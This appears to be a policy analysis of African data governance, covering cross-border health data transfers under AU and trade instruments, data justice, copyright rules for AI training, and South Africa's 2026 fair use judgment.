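The AU Framework does not bind Zambia or Kenya. It would encourage Zambia to consider whether the benefits of keeping all health data in the country outweigh the drawbacks, and to agree on reciprocal standards with Kenya. The clinic could cite this advice when lobbying to change the law, but could not rely on it in court.

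The Protocol would bind Zambia and Kenya only after it entered into force and both had ratified it. Even then, it would not cover a government clinic's records, because it excludes information held by or for the state. The private clinic's sale would probably count as digital trade.

The annex classifies health data as sensitive and lets Zambia restrict its transfer, but it also requires states to allow a transfer when the patient has consented. So Zambia's blanket rule would be difficult to apply to consenting patients, unless the government could justify it on grounds such as public health.

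It is less clear whether the clinic may send the other patients' records. The annex requires states to allow sensitive transfers that are necessary for digital trade, and lists five conditions: comparable protection in the receiving country, consent, official authorisation, due diligence by the sender, or compliance with security procedures. Because "or" joins the last two, meeting any one condition would be enough on a literal reading, so the clinic might send records without consent if it followed the security procedures. A regulator concerned about privacy would argue that the article's general power to restrict sensitive transfers still applies.

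The Kenyan company could not pass the records to a third party, such as an American partner, without consent from the patient or the competent authority.

| Instrument | Binding today? | Effect on the private clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Zambian and Kenyan law | Yes | Zambia requires local storage and processing; Kenya limits who may process the records |
| AU Framework | No | Encourages reciprocal standards and a review of localisation |
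| Digital Trade Protocol | No, pending entry into force and ratification by both countries | Would require Zambia to allow some transfers, including those with patient consent |

### Domestication and its obstacles

Domestication means turning continental policy into national law, policy and institutions. The implementation plan that Research ICT Africa helped to prepare was to include a tool to assess each country's capacity and a checklist to monitor its progress. In September 2023, Research ICT Africa, the AU Commission and the Association for Progressive Communications (an international digital rights network) held a school in Abuja that produced a domestication strategy, according to AfriSIG (2023).

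The Gambia is a more recent case. On 5 February 2026 Research ICT Africa published a news item, "Built with Gambians, for Gambians", under the topics of data policy and the AU Framework. The title fits the Framework's advice that countries develop their policies through national consultation, but it does not show that The Gambia has changed its law. To domesticate the Framework fully, The Gambia would need an independent regulator with money and staff, clear categories of data, and transfer rules that its neighbours accept.

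Enforcement is a problem across the continent. Priya Chetty of Research ICT Africa described fragmented laws and weak enforcement at a forum summarised in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #56 Shaping Africas Digital Future a Forum on Data Governance*. At the same forum, Kojo Boakye of Meta complained about following different data protection laws in different countries. He wanted governments to harmonise them through the AU Framework but warned against over-regulation. Meta would benefit from a single light set of rules, while addressing Chetty's concern would require regulators strong enough to enforce whatever rules they have.

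Differences in national transfer rules make it hard to achieve both aims. Zambia's storage requirement, Togo's prior authorisation and South Africa's choice of several legal grounds cannot all remain unchanged in a single digital market. Tech & Biz News NG reports that policy experts in the Africa Data Leadership Initiative are working on the Protocol's annexes along particular trade routes, hoping to remove barriers to secure transfers there. This could produce results before the whole continent agrees, but a regulator that cannot investigate a breach at home will have trouble assuring neighbouring countries that their citizens' data is safe.

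## Data justice and the data used to train AI

Research ICT Africa's 2023 submission to the UN's Global Digital Compact, which Rens helped to prepare, addressed who should gain when a company turns data into a product. Data protection law and trade rules determine when data may move, but they leave that question open.

### Data justice and collective harm

Research ICT Africa sets three conditions for data justice. Nobody should use data to deepen inequalities or undermine people's autonomy. The people data comes from should share in its value, and everyone should have access on fair terms to the opportunities it creates.

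Privacy rights address only part of this because they belong to individuals. A lender could collect repayment records from a township, with every customer's consent, and then raise interest rates for everyone who lives there. A newcomer would pay more because of her neighbours' records, even though the lender had handled her own information lawfully. The institute therefore wants communities to be protected from bias and discrimination and to share in the gains from collective data.

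It supports four economic rights:

- to benefit from one's data and avoid economic harm
- to have access to it, including for third parties of one's choice
- to appear appropriately in data, or to stay out of it
- to take part in governing data and the economic systems that depend on it

Workers could also pool their records in a data commons, which its members govern. Minibus or ride-hailing drivers might use their combined trip records to start a rival service. The institute wants governments to ban some practices completely, such as using biometric data to predict who will commit crimes, because better technology would not make them fair.

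Some of these claims are hard to reconcile. Each person who stays out of a dataset makes it less representative of her group. The institute also recognises "communal ownership of data", although in 2021 it questioned whether data can have a legal owner. A community could have a veto or a share of revenue without owning the data, but someone would still have to decide who represents millions of isiZulu speakers. The institute leaves such details to public participation in each country.

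### Public data and digital public goods

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for others and nobody is naturally excluded. The institute gives free-to-air radio as an example, but treats the internet as an impure public good because providers can cut off people who do not pay.

It calls for governments to value data by its usefulness to society as well as its market price. An advertiser would pay little for a survey of people who have never been online, but a government could use the survey to decide where to subsidise a network. Good surveys also reveal differences that averages conceal. Research ICT Africa's household data shows that internet access in Uganda rose between 2018 and 2022, but mainly among men, so the gender gap widened, while in South Africa the gap almost disappeared.

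The institute proposed paying for such data through a digital solidarity fund, financed by 1% of worldwide internet domain name registration fees.

Publishing more data would not be enough. The institute points out that although anyone may use open data in theory, powerful private companies can usually do the most with it. It calls a similar pattern in internet access the digital inequality paradox. As more people come online, inequality grows because those with good connections, money and skills gain far more than those who are barely connected.

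UN member states adopted the Compact in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a non-binding declaration. They endorsed digital public goods, including open data and open AI models, and agreed to create a working group on data governance. The group's remit includes sharing the benefits of data, which is the closest match to the institute's idea of data justice. The Compact contains no levy on domain names. Many other organisations had also asked for digital public goods, so the overlap does not show that the institute influenced the text.

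### The 2023 briefs on copyright

In the Compact submission, Research ICT Africa also described AI training as a problem of justice. AI developers use articles from behind paywalls and material scraped from public websites without permission. African publishers may therefore bear the cost of producing data while developers who contributed nothing to it profit.

In the same year, Rens, Hlomani and Msipa argued in a brief on AI research that African copyright laws should clearly authorise AI training. They said that legal uncertainty about copying text and images would hamper African developers. Africa needs its own AI because systems trained in the Global North already leave the continent out of both their training data and their outputs.

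In slides on South Africa's Copyright Amendment Bill, Rens and Hlomani explain why it is uncertain whether training AI infringes copyright. A developer may copy works while gathering them, and then copies them into a format that software can process. Adding labels may count as adapting them. Copyright owners control both copying and adaptation, so a developer could infringe copyright even if the finished model never produces a recognisable song.

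The Bill would introduce fair use, which lets a court allow unlicensed copying after considering its purpose, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. Rens and Hlomani wanted Parliament to keep this clause and add "computational analysis" to its treatment of research. They considered the European and British exceptions too narrow, and pointed out that the United States has fair use and leads the world in AI. This comparison is weak evidence for fair use because American companies also have far more capital and computing power.

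Their stronger argument is about cost, and Rens had made it on his own in 2020. He wrote in the Daily Maverick article *Africa must move now to ensure it is not left out* that only the best-resourced corporations could obtain permission for all their training data. A university that needed two million newspaper articles might have to find thousands of copyright holders. A licensing requirement could therefore protect the companies it was supposed to restrain.

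In the companion brief, *Generative AI and sustainable creativity*, Rens, Msipa and Hlomani (2023) oppose copyright in AI outputs because copyright is meant to reward human creativity and the livelihoods of creative people in Africa are already under threat. Rens and Hlomani add in their slides that AI companies do not need the incentive, since Microsoft had committed 11 billion dollars to OpenAI by January 2023 without any assurance that outputs would have copyright. They wanted the law to require a human author, because a list of excluded technologies would soon be out of date.

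Sarumi, Tsebee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing creativity and innovation through the protection of AI-generated works*, argue instead that African countries should protect such works. Microsoft's spending is only a partial answer to them. It shows that investors will pay for models, but it is little evidence about a small Lagos studio that spends months making a film with AI tools. A human authorship rule could still protect the studio's own script and editing, though a court might struggle to separate these from the software's contribution.

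### The South African broadcaster's archive

A research group at the University of Pretoria wanted to use news from the South African Broadcasting Corporation (SABC) to develop software for South African languages. The software would translate news, sort it by topic and identify names and parts of speech. Okorie (2025), in *The fair dealing/fair use landscape for artificial intelligence innovation and computational research*, reports that the group had sought permission for several years.

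A former SABC board member suggested that money explained the delay. The broadcaster got about 80% of its revenue from commercial sources and 3% from the state, so its staff may have feared giving away something they could sell later. After the group sent a written proposal in April 2023, the SABC was willing to grant a royalty-free licence but wanted to keep the rights in translations and in any labelled datasets with commercial potential. The researchers had planned to release their datasets for others to reuse, so a licence on those terms could have defeated much of the project's purpose.

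Okorie argues that researchers at public institutions do not need a licence for this work, because South Africa's Copyright Act of 1978 already permits fair dealing for research. No South African court has decided what "research" means in the Act, so Okorie relies on Canadian courts' broad interpretation of the word. The argument is also stronger for the SABC's articles than for its audio and video. According to Okorie, the research exception covers written works and broadcasts, but the Act allows fair dealing with films and sound recordings only for criticism, review and news reporting.

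A refusal to license data can stop work already under way. Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, used a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses texts to build models that translate English into 32 African languages. It had to stop using the collection when the Jehovah's Witnesses refused to license it.

As with the hospital records, a copyright licence would not settle the data protection question. Suppose the SABC's archive contains an interview in which a woman describes her HIV treatment in Tshivenda. The SABC can license the recording, but POPIA governs what researchers do with her voice and health information. Even if Parliament authorised AI training, the researchers would still need a lawful ground under POPIA. The Act allows some reuse of personal information in research, provided the researchers do not publish it in identifiable form. That condition is hard to meet for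 a group that wants to release recordings of people's voices.

### The 2025 paper on artists and secrecy

Rens alone wrote *Intellectual property policy for Just AI in Africa*, part of his institute's work on whether AI's benefits, harms and control are fairly distributed. He concentrates on artists. Developers train AI systems on copyright works without paying, claiming fair use or fair dealing. The systems then produce cheap substitutes that reduce demand for human work, and he expects the quality and diversity of creative work to fall along with its price.

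He also objects that companies use trade secrecy to hide their training data and their records of how people interact with their systems. A musician in Accra who suspects that a company copied her albums may be unable to prove it. Regulators have the same problem, and the Digital Trade Protocol's limits on demanding source code could make it worse. Disclosure would be useful whether or not training is lawful, because nobody can enforce the limits of an exception without knowing what a developer copied.

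Rens writes that litigation lacks clear precedent, but American courts had begun to provide some by 2025. Okorie describes a decision against Ross, whose legal search tool competed with Thomson Reuters, and another in which a judge found Anthropic's training on books highly transformative. Both decisions concern American law, so they can guide African judges but do not bind them.

Rens also says that South Africa recognised an AI system, DABUS, as a co-inventor. The country's patent office granted a patent in 2021 that named DABUS as inventor, but it did not examine whether applications met the substantive requirements of patent law, so the grant is weak evidence of how a South African court would rule. Sarumi and colleagues go further and cite South Africa as a country that has begun to recognise AI as an author, which is a matter of copyright, not patents.

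### Whether the texts conflict

The 2023 brief supports authorising AI training, while in 2025 Rens criticises companies that train on artists' work without paying. He had already expressed both support for AI training and concern for artists in his 2020 article, where he named a training exception and a human authorship rule as Africa's immediate priorities and warned that AI products would undercut African musicians. He described AI music then as sounding more like human music than like random noise. The technology has improved greatly since, which makes his warning more urgent and may explain the change of emphasis.

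The two positions still conflict over payment to artists. The human authorship rule limits what companies can own, but does not require them to pay for training data. It also does little to stop AI output from replacing artists' work, because a supermarket that wants background music does not need exclusive rights in it. If the law permitted all training, artists would lose their main claim to payment.

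Rens and Hlomani answered in 2023 that large technology companies do not need an exception because their terms of service already let them use millions of people's images and texts. But Rens noted two years later that these companies rely on fair use in court, so they evidently want to use more than their terms of service allow. The institute's remark about open data also applies here, because a general permission to train AI would be worth most to the companies with the most computing power.

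The slides also state that AI outputs infringe copyright "very very rarely". That claim now looks too confident given the many infringement cases that Rens cites in 2025, although those cases do not prove it wrong.

The positions are compatible if the exception has limits. The slides allow for such limits, since they recommend permitting "most" computational analysis and using a flexible provision to balance the competing interests.

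### Possible rules

| Rule | University researchers | African start-ups | Large foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence required for all training | Often cannot afford it | Often cannot afford it | Can pay, or already hold user data |
| All training permitted | Free to train | Free to train | Free to train, with the most computing power |
| Only non-commercial research permitted | Free to train | Need licences | Need licences |
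| Fair use, judged partly by market effect | Probably protected | Depends on the product | At risk if outputs replace the originals |

Mareka (2026) favours treating research and business differently, arguing that commercial generative AI makes it harder for artists to profit from copyright, but that non-commercial researchers should have unimpeded access to protected works. Nigeria's Copyright Act of 2022 already lists non-commercial research as a permitted purpose.

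Such a rule would help the Pretoria group but could hurt organisations that combine public and commercial work. Ghana NLP, for instance, charges for some of its language tools and contributes other resources freely, according to Okorie and Marivate (2024), in *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright*. A foreign company could also use the rule to avoid licensing, by funding a university to build a dataset without licences and then training a commercial product on it. To prevent this, the exception would also have to restrict later uses of the dataset.

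Many creators want to be asked for consent or paid when their work is used to train AI. A 2025 opinion article in the Mail & Guardian calls for opt-in or opt-out licensing and for companies to disclose their data sources. SAMRO (2026), which represents music creators in southern Africa, wants legal certainty and effective ways for them to earn money from their work in a market dominated by global platforms and AI.

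Payment schemes have practical difficulties. If a developer paid 20 million rand for ten million works, each work would earn two rand on average, before administrative costs. The money also might not reach the artists. Scott (2026), in *Sign the Copyright Bill*, argues that South African musicians need protection from exploitation by the collecting societies that are supposed to pay them.

Copyright payments would also not reach many people who supply language data. In one East African project that Okorie and Marivate describe, volunteers donated recordings of their voices. The licence allows commercial use, so a company could build a product from the recordings and sell it to the volunteers' own communities. CIPIT's *Rethinking Ownership, Authorship, and Value Creation in Intellectual Property Policy*, published in April 2026, recommends community-centred protection for Indigenous knowledge,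 fair access to data, and investment in local datasets and computing. A June 2026 opinion article from the University of Johannesburg urges Africans to supply AI systems with data themselves by writing and publishing more in their own languages. Without rules on consent or benefit-sharing, foreign developers could use that material too.

### The 2026 judgment on fair use

South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled on the Copyright Amendment Bill in June 2026. The majority upheld the fair use clause but rejected broad exceptions that would have let educational institutions copy textbooks, according to the court's *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2026).

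The Constitutional Court did not rule on AI training, and lawyers disagree about the emphasis of its judgment. Adams & Adams' *Constitutional Court Delivers Landmark but Incomplete Copyright Ruling* (2026) argues that the court's reading of fair use excludes mass copying for commercial AI systems whose outputs compete with the originals. The firm represented a party admitted to advise the court, and its article is sympathetic to rights holders. A more favourable analysis, *Constitutional Court Judgement on the Copyright Amendment Bill in South Africa* (2026), stresses the court's support for flexibility, innovation and new works that transform old ones.

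If Adams & Adams is right, fair use may come close to reconciling Rens's two concerns. A university translation project has a research purpose and does not replace the evening news, whereas a commercial music generator may compete directly with the musicians whose work it was trained on. The disadvantage is uncertainty, which the 2023 brief was meant to remove. Neither the 1978 Act nor the Bill has an express exception for text and data mining, so a researcher might have to defend the project in court, which large companies can afford more easily than universities.

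The Bill is also not yet law. Parliament must first correct the rejected provisions, and Broughton (2026), in *Blind SA Takes Minister to Court Over Access to World Libraries*, reports that the trade minister was still waiting for it in October. The 1978 Act therefore still applies to South African researchers. The British comparison in the 2023 slides is also out of date. Rens and Hlomani noted that Britain was considering changes to its narrow exception, but according to the law firm Werksmans, its government had backed away from a broad exception by March 2026 after opposition from creative industries.

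### The Continental AI Strategy and what remains after AI

The AU released its Continental AI Strategy in August 2024. Gervasi, in *AI, Africa and Regulatory Futures?*, lists its five pillars: obtaining the benefits of AI, building capacity, reducing risks, encouraging investment, and regional and international cooperation. The strategy's fifteen action areas include national governance systems, government use of AI and support for start-ups.

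These aims fit both of Rens's concerns, but do not determine whether a developer must pay for training data. States would have to decide that in their own copyright laws or in continental agreements. Rens suggested in 2020 that they agree on a copyright exception for training through the African Continental Free Trade Area. CIPIT notes in a July 2026 study that AI strategies can shape later legislation even where they leave such issues open.

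In his essay *After AI in Africa*, Rens (2025) argues that the current surge of investment in AI is bound to end, whether it is a bubble or a boom. A bubble would subside, while a successful general technology would become part of other products and attract less money and attention. He therefore wants policymakers to ask what infrastructure will remain afterwards. He compares AI with southern Africa's minerals revolution, which began in the 1860s.

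Investment had not subsided by the end of 2026, but Rens gave no date, so this does not refute him. His alternatives are less distinct than they seem, however, because investors can overspend on a useful technology, as they did on railways in the nineteenth century.

The railways also show that lasting infrastructure can benefit people elsewhere more than the people around it. In *Why did Railways Hurt Basotho Farmers?*, Fourie quotes a missionary who reported in 1887 that farmers in Basutoland, now Lesotho, could not sell their harvest. They had supplied grain to the diamond town of Kimberley until trains brought in cheaper wheat from the Cape Colony and overseas.

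Data centres could have similar effects if they use scarce electricity and mainly serve foreign customers. Africa Is a Country's *The grid inside the grid* (2026) proposes that contracts require investment in the shared electricity grid and meaningful local access to computing. Governments could act on Rens's question by setting such conditions while they still have something to offer investors.

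Datasets can also stay useful after a boom ends. A labelled collection of Setswana news would cost far less than a data centre and would still be useful when today's chips were obsolete. Whether anyone could use it would depend on terms like those the SABC proposed to the Pretoria researchers.
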